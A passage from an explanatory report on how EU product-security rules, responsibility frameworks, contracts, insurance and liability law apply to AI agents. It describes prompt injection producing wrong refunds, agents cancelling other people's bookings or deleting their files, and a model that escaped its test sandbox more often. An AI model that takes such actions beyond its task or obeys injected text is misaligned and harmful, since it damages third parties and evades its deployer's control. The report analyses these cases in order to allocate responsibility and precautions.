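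The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) says that a manufacturer should treat a ready-made online service from another company much like a bought-in component. The draft doesn't discuss hosted AI models, but its reasoning suggests that the same model can have three different positions.

| How a customer reaches the hosted model | Likely position under the Act | Who must secure or check it |
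|---|---|---|
| In a browser, with nothing installed | Outside the Act | Nobody under this Act |
| Through an app from the model's own developer | Part of the app | The model developer |
| Through an app from a company that rents the model | Similar to a component | The app's maker |

If Ines uses the model developer's assistant app on her phone, the Act probably requires the developer to secure the app and the hosted model together. If she opens the same assistant in a browser, the Act probably doesn't apply, even though the risk to Larkfield's orders is the same.

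CMS concludes more broadly that any business that builds a model into its own product is a manufacturer, whether it rents or downloads the model. That is right for installed products, but a vendor that offers its agent only through a website would first have to fall within the Act's scope.

A separate EU law, NIS2, governs the security of online services, but it generally covers cloud providers only if they are at least medium-sized. A small company that sells its agent through a browser may therefore fall outside both laws, though the GDPR would still apply to any personal data.

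The rule on remote services may do more for business systems than for models. The Act's introduction gives the example of a phone app that needs its maker's database or programming interface, and treats that service as part of the product. If a gym's software supplier offered members a booking app, the server behind the app would be part of the supplier's product. Because the Act requires products to prevent unauthorised access, the supplier would have to stop one member from cancelling another's place, whichever agent sent the request. The Act would not require that check if members could book only through a website.

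Larkfield could become a manufacturer in the same way by offering a shopping app, even a free one. In the Commission's draft example of a banking app, the product includes the interface that receives the app's requests but not the ledger behind it, although the bank must assess the risks the ledger creates. By analogy, the Act would cover the interface through which Larkfield's app requests refunds but not the whole order database. If shoppers' assistants used the same interface, a single ownership check there would cover requests from both the app and the assistants.

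Older software is largely exempt. A product on the market before 11 December 2027 has only the reporting duties until somebody substantially modifies it, and Orrick notes that even then not all of the product must comply. Opening an old booking system to agents might count as a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the final guidance, adding an interface that outsiders can reach can qualify if the change was not foreseen in the original risk assessment. The Commission's draft also describes a dashboard that could only display data from machines until an update let it control them. Giving a refund tool to a bookkeeping agent that could previously only read orders would be a close parallel.

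### Is MCP's foundation an open-source steward?

The Act sets lighter rules for organisations that support free software without selling it. An **open-source software steward** is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. The steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. It can't be fined under the Act, according to the compliance vendor Sorena.

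MCP's specification is a document, so the Act is more likely to apply to the official software kits that developers use to build hosts and servers. In a very similar draft example from the Commission, a non-profit publishes a free software development kit, its members pay fees, and their employees write code for the kit. The Commission treats the non-profit as the steward and gives its members no responsibility for the kit's compliance.

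By that example, the foundation behind MCP is probably a steward for the official kits. A steward must be a legal person, so the role might belong to the Linux Foundation rather than the Agentic AI Foundation within it. The draft also links responsibility for open-source software to control over its development and releases. This creates some doubt, because employees of Anthropic and other companies make many of the development and release decisions for MCP. But they do so as maintainers of a shared project, which favours treating the foundation as the steward.

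How much a steward must report depends on the help it provides:

| Support from the foundation | What it must report |
|---|---|
| Branding, events and governance only | Nothing, though it should pass on flaws it hears about |
| Computer systems for development, such as code hosting | Severe incidents affecting those systems and the software's security |
| Developers, releases or security fixes | Actively exploited flaws that it learns of |

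If member companies' employees do all the engineering, the foundation could argue that it provides only hosting and governance. Neither the foundation nor the companies whose staff wrote the code would then have a duty to report an attack on a flaw in the kits. Those companies would still have duties for their own products, so a company that sells an installed application containing a kit would have to report attacks on that application.

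Steward status would also change little about the kits' design. MCP's maintainers already accept private reports of flaws and coordinate repairs, which is much of what a steward's policy must encourage. The Act does not hold stewards to the security standards for finished products, so it would not settle the dispute over which commands the kits should run. Manufacturers that use the kits must ship secure settings, so each would have to solve that problem in its own product.

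### Where a model differs from a library

Supply-chain rules work best for components such as software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Each version is a fixed file, and developers can calculate a fingerprint from it that changes if anyone alters a single character. If two companies' copies have the same fingerprint, they contain the same code, including the same flaws. When somebody finds a flaw, both companies can check their component lists for that version and install the repaired one.

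An open-weight model is also a fixed file, so Larkfield could check its fingerprint before using it. With a rented model, Larkfield can check only the name, and the developer can change the model, its safeguards or the instructions around it without changing that name. CMS warns that such an update can alter a product's security assumptions overnight.

The Commission's draft guidance would not treat a major change to another company's cloud service as a substantial modification of the product that relies on it, because the manufacturer doesn't control the service. It only encourages manufacturers to have their suppliers tell them about changes, and to reconsider the risks when they hear of one. But if the bookkeeping vendor shipped an open-weight model inside its product and then replaced it, the vendor would be changing its own product and might need a new conformity assessment. The vendor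 would therefore have a lighter duty if it used a cloud model, even though it would have less control over that model.

Even an accurate component list doesn't describe how a model behaves. The entries for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would differ only in the version number, yet the older model reached outside its test sandbox far more often. CMS expects manufacturers to also need a component list for machine learning. Such a list could include the training data and test results. That would help, but Larkfield could not learn from the developer's tests how the model handles Larkfield's refund tool.

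A repaired version of a software library removes a bug, whereas a model update can make prompt injection less likely to succeed but isn't certain to stop it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to be sold "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", but Mayoral-Vilches explains that this requirement depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. Read literally, it might keep every agent that reads strangers' text off the market. Orrick adds that if the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose. The Act could therefore push vendors towards limits that don't depend on the model, such as removing a bookkeeping agent's power to issue refunds or requiring an employee to approve each one.

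Official standards give vendors little help with this so far. Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that none of the product-specific standards planned under the Act was for AI. A company that sells a coding agent as a code editor add-on may have to follow both general product-security standards and separate AI security standards. Different committees write the two sets, and there is no published guide to how they fit together.

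The library model is easier to apply to tool descriptions than to hosted models. A remote server can send a harmless description when Larkfield approves it and a malicious one a month later, without anybody installing an update. But the description is only text, so the host can store a fingerprint of the approved version and, if the description changes, block the tool until somebody reviews it. This check would not catch a server that kept its description and changed its code, as postmark-mcp did.

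The closest substitute for a hosted model's fingerprint is a set of tests that the vendor repeats on a schedule and after every announced change. But the tests can miss small changes, and an unannounced update can do harm before the next run. The vendor therefore also needs a fixed version or advance notice of changes from the developer. The AI Act's supplier agreements cover only high-risk agents, so for its bookkeeping agent, Larkfield has to negotiate these terms with the vendor, and the vendor has to negotiate them with the developer.

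## How contracts, responsibility tables and insurance divide the work

Before Larkfield and its bookkeeping vendor can agree on notice of model changes, they have to settle who is responsible for what. Cloud computing companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, answered a similar question with a **shared responsibility model**, a table that divides security tasks between the supplier and the customer. Amazon's cloud business set one out more than fifteen years ago, as Chuvala notes in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

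### Where the cloud's line runs

The supplier secures the service it runs, and the customer secures its own data, user accounts and settings. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) explains that this division depends on the type of service.

| Type of service | What Larkfield might rent | Supplier secures | Larkfield secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (IaaS) | Bare servers | Buildings, machines and network | Operating system, database, shop software, data and accounts |
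| Platform (PaaS) | A managed database | The above, plus the operating system and database software | Shop software, data and accounts |
| Software (SaaS) | A finished online shop | The above, plus the shop software | Data, accounts and settings |

The model works because Amazon and Larkfield can each carry out and inspect their own part independently. Amazon can guard its buildings without knowing what Larkfield sells, and Larkfield can change a password without asking Amazon. The same published table of responsibilities applies to every customer.

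Customers misread the table when they assume that a secure service makes their data secure. In 2019 a hacker got through a firewall that the bank Capital One had misconfigured on Amazon's cloud, and stole data on about 100 million Americans. The US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million. Customers can also blame themselves for failures that were the supplier's responsibility. The Australian gym rented finished booking software, so the supplier should have provided the missing check on cancellations.

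### Tables for AI agents

Responsibility for an agent is harder to divide because the agent's model, instructions, tools and surroundings all affect each action. Anthropic warns in *Trustworthy agents* that an overly permissive tool or badly configured software can undo the benefit of a well-trained model. Several organisations have still drawn up responsibility tables for agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, previously divided 247 security objectives among five roles, from cloud provider to customer. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) extends that work to agents. It adds an "agent owner", who is accountable for everything the agent does and can't pass that accountability on. For Larkfield's support agent, the owner would presumably be Larkfield.

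The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published its own table in May in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework has five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Chuvala noted in June that versions for particular suppliers were still on CoSAI's list of future work.

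Some suppliers specify which security tasks fall to the customer. Anthropic's *Security model* requires customers who run an agent's tools on their own machines to restrict the tools' permissions and network access and look after the logs. Anthropic states that it doesn't inspect these customers' set-up and can't know when someone has stolen a customer's key.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides the work between a business and the company that runs its agent platform. It differs from CoSAI's table on several of the tasks that matter most to Larkfield.

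| Task | CoSAI's framework | OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness, the application developer for guardrails and data access controls, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the agent may reach | The business should ensure that untrusted text can't authorise a sensitive action, and whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome |
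| Tool permissions | The application developer is accountable for data connections, and the organisation sets business rules and monitors use | The business decides what the agent may do, and a platform that holds credentials must protect them and enforce the access it provides |
| Logging | The application developer and agent platform supply records of the agent's actions, and the organisation decides whether retention rules apply | The business collects the records and finds out what evidence the provider can supply |
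| Model changes | The model provider documents versions and changes | The business reviews the agent when it gains new tools, data, autonomy or surroundings, a list that doesn't mention a new model |

CoSAI and OpenAI differ most on prompt injection. CoSAI gives the model provider a share of the accountability, while OpenAI, which is a model provider, leaves responsibility for the outcome with the deployer. Both would still have Larkfield limit what a misled agent can reach.

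CoSAI doesn't fully follow its principle of one accountable party. Its summary table shows the customer's duties across five layers and four types of service, and 11 of the 20 entries are "shared". CoSAI explains that "shared" means each side has its own defined duties, so a customer can divide those entries further. But for the most autonomous agents, the framework gives the agent platform and the application developer "shared accountability" for the same behaviour.

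The framework also shifts accountability from the business to the vendor as an agent gains independence. If Larkfield's bookkeeper starts every correction herself, Larkfield is accountable for it. If the agent plans the corrections and she only approves them, the vendor, as application developer, is accountable for the agent's behaviour. This makes sense where the vendor's design determines what the agent does. But it could also give Larkfield a reason to supervise less, although Larkfield would still be accountable for setting the agent's limits.

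### Jobs that nobody accepts

Neither document makes anyone responsible for **retesting after a model change**. CoSAI warns that without clear assignments, healthcare organisations can't tell who validates model changes, but it requires the model provider only to document them. If the developer of the bookkeeping vendor's model releases a new version, neither document requires anyone to test it with Larkfield's refund tool.

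CoSAI's list of roles includes users, application developers and model providers, but not a business whose system somebody else's agent enters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, comes closer to covering such a business. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes agent security as a shared responsibility and includes companies that host services used by agents among those responsible. Larkfield's refund server is such a service.

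It is also unclear who must pay for **the loss from a successful injection**. Under CoSAI's framework, the model provider must deal with the model's weakness, but the framework sets no penalty for failing to and leaves compensation to contracts and the law. Security Boulevard complains that AI vendors often classify real attacks as "social engineering" or misuse by the customer. Larkfield therefore has to look in its contracts for any promise to pay.

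### What model developers promise their customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that rent its models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) supplement its general business agreement with rules for particular products. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the rules on agents to 30 September 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for actions | The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where output needs human review | The customer is responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on its behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them |
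| Warranty of performance | None, because the service comes "as is" | No promise that the service will meet the customer's needs or that OpenAI will correct defects |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover claims by outsiders) | Covers intellectual property claims | Covers intellectual property claims |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Notice of model changes | None, although changes to the terms normally need 30 days' notice | None in the *Service terms* |

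OpenAI's warranty position comes from the 2026 business agreement, which ConductAtlas (2026) quotes. The limit comes from the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. In an undated and probably older version, *Business Terms*, OpenAI promised that the services would match their documentation in all important respects, but similarly refused to guarantee that it would correct defects. The refusal alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has dropped the promise.

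Suppose Larkfield pays Anthropic €150 a month for the model behind its support agent. Under these terms, it could normally recover at most €1,800. If a fraudster's hidden note caused €3,000 of wrong refunds in a day, that would cover 60% of the loss, and Larkfield would first have to show that Anthropic had broken the agreement. That would be difficult because Anthropic doesn't promise accurate output. A European customer would also have to take the dispute to an arbitrator in Dublin, which could easily cost more than €1,800.

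Lost data gets even less protection. Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses, including lost data and lost profits, so Larkfield might recover nothing if its agent deleted the customer database.

The indemnities don't help with wrong refunds either, because they cover claims such as a photographer's complaint that the model copied her work. Both companies also exclude some claims that arise from combining their service with other companies' products, and an agent almost always combines such products.

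Customers indemnify Anthropic in return. Larkfield would have to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data that Larkfield supplied or to uses that Anthropic prohibits. The limit on liability doesn't apply to indemnities, so Larkfield could in principle owe Anthropic more for such a claim than Anthropic could owe Larkfield for a disastrous tool call.

A limit of one year's fees is normal for software. Common Paper, which provides standard contracts, reports that 96% of agreements for online software set the general limit equal to the fees. The limit matters more for agents because the potential loss can be much larger than the price. An ordinary reporting program may show Larkfield the wrong total, but an agent with a refund tool can pay out money by mistake.

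### What a vendor can add

Larkfield has a better chance of negotiating with its bookkeeping vendor than with a large developer. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that more AI deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to fix output that falls short. For the bookkeeping agent, useful terms would include:

- 30 days' notice of a new model, with the old one available until Larkfield's tests pass;
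- no new tools or permissions without Larkfield's written consent;
- access to the vendor's logs within a day of a suspected error;
- repayment of wrong refunds up to an agreed amount when the agent exceeds its instructions.

The vendor takes a risk by promising notice that its own supplier hasn't promised to give. Using a fixed version of the model would reduce that risk. Apart from this, contracts tend to pass obligations on to the customer. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, advises companies that build on a model to pass the developer's conditions on to their own customers. Larkfield may therefore accept restrictions written by a developer it has never dealt with, without getting any rights against it.

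### How much weight the 17% figure can bear

AI customers appear to get weaker promises than other software customers. Only 17% of AI contracts promise that the product will work as its documentation describes, compared with 42% of ordinary online software contracts. The figures come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and State of AI, a website on AI business, dates them to March 2025. Mack reports them in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal technology.

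Mack calls the material "a sampling of contracts" and doesn't give its size. The margin of error on 17% would be about 7 percentage points either way with 100 AI contracts, and about 13 with 30. Even with the wider margin, AI contracts would still have the lower rate, provided that the sample was representative.

The 42% is harder to interpret because it may depend on how many of the contracts were negotiated. In a separate, undated analysis of online software contracts, TermScout found such a warranty in 34% of 586 contracts drafted by vendors and in 68% of 90 negotiated contracts. At those rates, a group with about one negotiated contract for every three vendor drafts would have the warranty in roughly 42% of its contracts. If Mack's ordinary contracts included a larger share of negotiated deals than her AI contracts did, part of the gap would reflect bargaining rather than AI.

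The article also reports that 17% of AI contracts commit the vendor to complying with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary software contracts. This figure is separate from the 17% mentioned earlier.

Based on these figures, AI vendors' contracts in early 2025 probably offered fewer warranties than other software contracts, but the figures don't show what vendors offer now. A warranty that software will work as documented may also be worth less for AI. If the documentation warns that a model sometimes makes mistakes, a model that refunds the wrong order has still worked as documented. Larkfield would get more from a specific promise, such as no more than one wrong refund in 1,000 on an agreed set of tests.

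### When the customer brings the agent

These bargains require a contract between the parties. Ines has one with the provider of her assistant and another with Larkfield when she buys a lamp. But Larkfield has none with the assistant's provider or the model's developer, so it can't require either of them to give notice of a model swap, keep logs or repay a loss.

Existing agreements tend to leave responsibility with Ines. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them, and OpenAI's rules on agents do much the same. Larkfield could add a similar clause to its shop's terms, within the limits of consumer law. Ines would then be responsible under both contracts, although she can't retrain the model or add a check to Larkfield's server.

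Larkfield can get a contract with one large platform by publishing an app in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* apply to any business that connects its service this way, including through an MCP server. Under the *Service terms*, the business must ensure that the app and the connected service follow OpenAI's rules. The user is "solely responsible" for actions taken through the app, such as reserving a table at a restaurant. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which OpenAI disclaims liability for other companies' services. So even with this contract, responsibility for a mistaken refund request still falls mainly on Ines.

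Larkfield could refuse every assistant whose provider hasn't signed the shop's own terms. A large marketplace might manage this, but a small lamp shop would mostly lose customers. Ten assistant providers and a million shops would also need ten million separate agreements, which would be impractical.

Another option is a common rulebook, like the ones payment card networks use. A shop has no contract with each customer's bank, but both accept the card network's rules, which determine who bears the cost of a disputed payment. One for agents would cut the number of agreements in this case from ten million to 1,000,010, just as MCP cut the number of connectors. The rules could require providers to identify their agents, keep logs and repay certain losses. MCP has no rules on compensation.

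### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Larkfield could buy insurance against losses that its contracts leave with it, but some ordinary policies now exclude AI-related claims. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts* reports that the insurer Hamilton excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI from professional liability policies. It also reports that W. R. Berkley, another insurer, has an AI exclusion for policies on directors' liability, professional errors and breaches of duty by people who manage others' money. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026.

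An AI exclusion in a vendor's insurance policy can hurt the vendor's customers. If the bookkeeping vendor promises to repay up to €50,000 but has little money of its own, repayment depends on its insurer. Larkfield should therefore ask to see the policy's AI exclusions before relying on the promise.

Insurers have reason to be cautious because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1 in 200 chance of losing €50,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, costing €2.5 million. If one faulty model update causes that loss at every shop, the claims total €500 million, and premiums based on €2.5 million a year would fall far short.

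Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI risks. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This could help a business that switches to a worse model, but it may not pay for errors that a model makes at its usual rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with a security standard and audits.

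An insurer can also influence who takes precautions. State of AI reports that several insurers now ask for evidence of AI governance when customers renew their policies. An insurer could also require an ownership check or charge less to shops that have one, as fire insurers do with alarms. The insurer would need to decide whether a policy priced for one model covers its replacement, so Larkfield should ask before its support agent changes models.

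Larkfield can show an insurer its daily limit on automatic refunds, which applies to every model its shoppers bring, even though it can't say which models those will be next month.

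## Who pays after harm

A liability insurer pays only if its customer is legally responsible for someone's loss, which is often uncertain when an AI agent caused the loss. After an agent removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney pointed out that software can't be liable because it is not a legal person. *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack* (Paganini, 2026) lists the parties Delaney said might be liable: the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or the operator of the vulnerable system. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* adds that there is little settled law on which of them, if any, would have to pay.

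Delaney doesn't separately list the company that supplied the gym's booking software, though that company could have added the missing check. The stranger lost only a place in a queue, so nobody had much reason to sue, but a similar mistake could easily do more harm.

### One deleted booking

Suppose Clara has booked a whole guesthouse for a family party. Ben asks his AI assistant to get him rooms there for the same weekend. The guesthouse rents booking software that doesn't check who may cancel a booking, so the assistant deletes Clara's and reserves the rooms for Ben. Clara has to pay €1,000 more for rooms elsewhere.

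Clara's simplest claim is probably against the guesthouse for breach of contract, because it promised her the rooms. She usually wouldn't have to prove that it was careless. The guesthouse could then try to recover the money from its software supplier, up to any cap in their contract. But if the guesthouse goes bankrupt, she needs a claim against someone she has no contract with.

The usual claim of this kind is **negligence**. Clara would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates.

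| Defendant | What Clara could call careless | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | He gave the assistant a task it couldn't properly complete and didn't supervise it | He asked for rooms, not for a cancellation |
| The assistant's provider | It let the assistant cancel bookings without asking anyone | The booking system accepted the request |
| The model developer | It released a model that takes harmful shortcuts | It couldn't know whose booking this was |
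| The booking software's supplier | It left out a cheap and well-known check | The assistant misused the gap |
| The guesthouse | It chose unsafe software | It couldn't inspect or change the software |

Clara's case against the supplier looks strongest. The gym incident was widely reported in August 2026, so a supplier could hardly claim now that such a cancellation was unforeseeable. The case against Ben depends on what he knew. If the assistant had told him it would remove another guest and he had agreed, he would be responsible for something close to a deliberate wrong.

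If Clara sued the model developer, she would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that this is harder while the norms for reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging.

Clara may also go uncompensated because her loss is purely financial, with no injury or damage to her property. Courts in England, Australia and the United States often refuse compensation for such losses in negligence cases because they worry that one mistake could otherwise make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people.

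In the EU, Clara may do better under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation, including for financial loss, from an organisation that harmed them by breaching the regulation. If the missing check made the booking system's security inadequate, Clara could claim from the guesthouse or its supplier. Either could avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

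### Responsibility for someone who acts for you

An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. A person who appoints a human agent is generally responsible for what the agent does within the authority given. If these rules applied to software, Clara could claim from Ben without proving that he was careless.

Mallesons' *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by an Australian law firm, explains that the rules fit badly because an AI agent is an IT system, not an employee or an agent in the legal sense. The rules also have limits. An employer is generally not liable for an employee who is "on a frolic of their own", and a principal is generally not liable for acts beyond the agent's real or apparent authority. These limits would help Ben, who authorised a booking but not the removal of another guest. Courts that copied the rules exactly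 would therefore excuse users when an AI agent does something unexpected, which is when victims most need compensation.

Mallesons advises businesses to assume that they will be liable for their agents, partly because of a Canadian decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

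The tribunal decided that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a chatbot or an ordinary page supplies it. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Also, the chatbot belonged to the defendant and only gave information. *Moffatt* would help Clara if the guesthouse's own agent had deleted her booking, but it doesn't show whether Ben is responsible for an assistant that another company built.

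*Mobley v. Workday*, an American case, concerns the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that the tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the court allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools had discriminated.

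In *Mobley*, the legal "agent" is the company, not its software. The ruling rests on discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, so Clara couldn't simply use it against a supplier of booking software. It is more relevant to a vendor whose recruitment software rejects applicants on Larkfield's behalf, because it suggests that the vendor can sometimes be liable for discrimination itself.

Christina Lee, a legal scholar at the University of San Diego, argues that agency law also overlooks developers' lasting influence over the agents they sell. She calls developers "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, a developer could instruct a shopping agent to favour shops that share revenue with the developer, and the user would never see the instruction. Lee would adapt duties such as loyalty to account for this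 influence. That would mainly protect Ben from his assistant's provider, though she also wants to protect outsiders like Clara.

### Hacking law and *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It also lets some victims sue. In 2026 a US appeals court had to decide who "accesses" a website when an AI agent uses it.

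Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

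The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The court considered the assistant a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity on the facts presented. The judges said they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence.

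The result also depended on Comet's design, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat an agent differently if its provider's servers do contact the other company's directly. Many assistants send requests from their provider's machines, so they don't closely resemble Comet, though Ben might not notice the difference.

Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in the same post as McCarthy, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. If it is users who access the site, they may also be the ones who break those terms.

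Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 10 September the appeals court rejected its latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, and told customers that using an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they accepted.

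An earlier dispute suggests why contract law may work better. LinkedIn first relied on the CFAA and failed to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles. It later won on breach of contract, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray.

Hacking law would probably not help Clara. Ben intended to book rooms, not to break into anything, and it is hard to attribute criminal intent to software. A private claimant under the CFAA must also usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that existing law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would be criminal for a person (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

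In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court examined what that side's programmer had known. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but when a model chooses for itself to cancel a booking, there may be no person who had the relevant knowledge.

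### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It therefore covers agents that people use only in a browser, most of which fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers include makers of AI systems and firms that write software for their own use.

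Its main weakness for business systems is the short list of losses it covers.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Clara pays €1,000 more for rooms | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The guesthouse loses its booking records | No, because it uses the data professionally |
| Larkfield pays €3,000 in wrong refunds | No, because only individuals can claim, and the loss is purely financial |
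| An agent deletes Clara's family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes files that Clara uses partly for work | No |
| A defective agent ruins a laptop that Clara uses partly for work | Yes |
| An agent's mistake injures somebody | Yes |

So the directive doesn't help with the deleted booking. Suppose instead that Clara keeps family photographs with an online storage company. Ben asks his assistant to tidy his own albums, and the assistant deletes Clara's because the company's server doesn't check who owns an album. A specialist recovers the photographs for €1,000. Clara can claim that money under the directive, even though the deleted booking involved the same amount and much the same mistake.

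A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The storage company's server is probably defective by this standard, and the assistant may be too. If the model was defective, Clara could also claim from the model developer as the maker of a component. A volunteer who wrote a free connector outside any business would not be liable, but a company that built the connector into its product could be.

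All the liable parties would owe Clara compensation jointly, and none could use its terms of service to limit what it owes her. They also could not reduce her compensation by blaming an outsider who exploited the defect. A warning that the assistant "may make mistakes" would not make a defective assistant safe. The companies could ask for a reduction if Clara's own negligence, such as ignoring a security update, had contributed to the loss.

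A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might try this defence after a new kind of model failure. It would be much harder to use for a missing ownership check or prompt injection, because both are well known.

**Disclosure and presumptions** make it easier for victims to prove a case. If Clara presents a plausible claim, a court can order a company to hand over relevant evidence and explain it in an understandable form. Courts must limit these orders to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. They must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

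- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred;
- the product obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use.

If the case is so technical that proof would still be excessively difficult, Clara needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her loss. One example in the directive is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can contest each of these presumptions.

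**A model swap** can bring an old product under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a substantial modification after the start date may do this. If product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

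Suppose the provider launched the assistant in 2025 and replaces its model in 2027. If the new model takes destructive actions far more often and the provider hadn't planned for such a change, the assistant probably counts as a new product from the day of the swap, which starts a new ten-year limit on claims. If another company makes the swap outside the provider's control, that company can become liable as the manufacturer, except for damage related to parts it didn't affect.

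Releasing a better model doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. But a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that its product needed.

**National laws** must put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the only countries that had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. A directive can't by itself impose duties on private companies, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older national rules, which courts must interpret in line with the directive where possible.

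Reed Smith also found differences between the drafts. Finland will exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, as the directive allows. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that might make it easier for victims to use the presumption for difficult cases, but it isn't clear that the directive permits this.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a careless company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive would have helped businesses as well as individuals and covered any kind of damage that national law recognises. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and legislators failed to agree. Larkfield therefore has to rely on its contracts and national negligence law.

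### What American law adds

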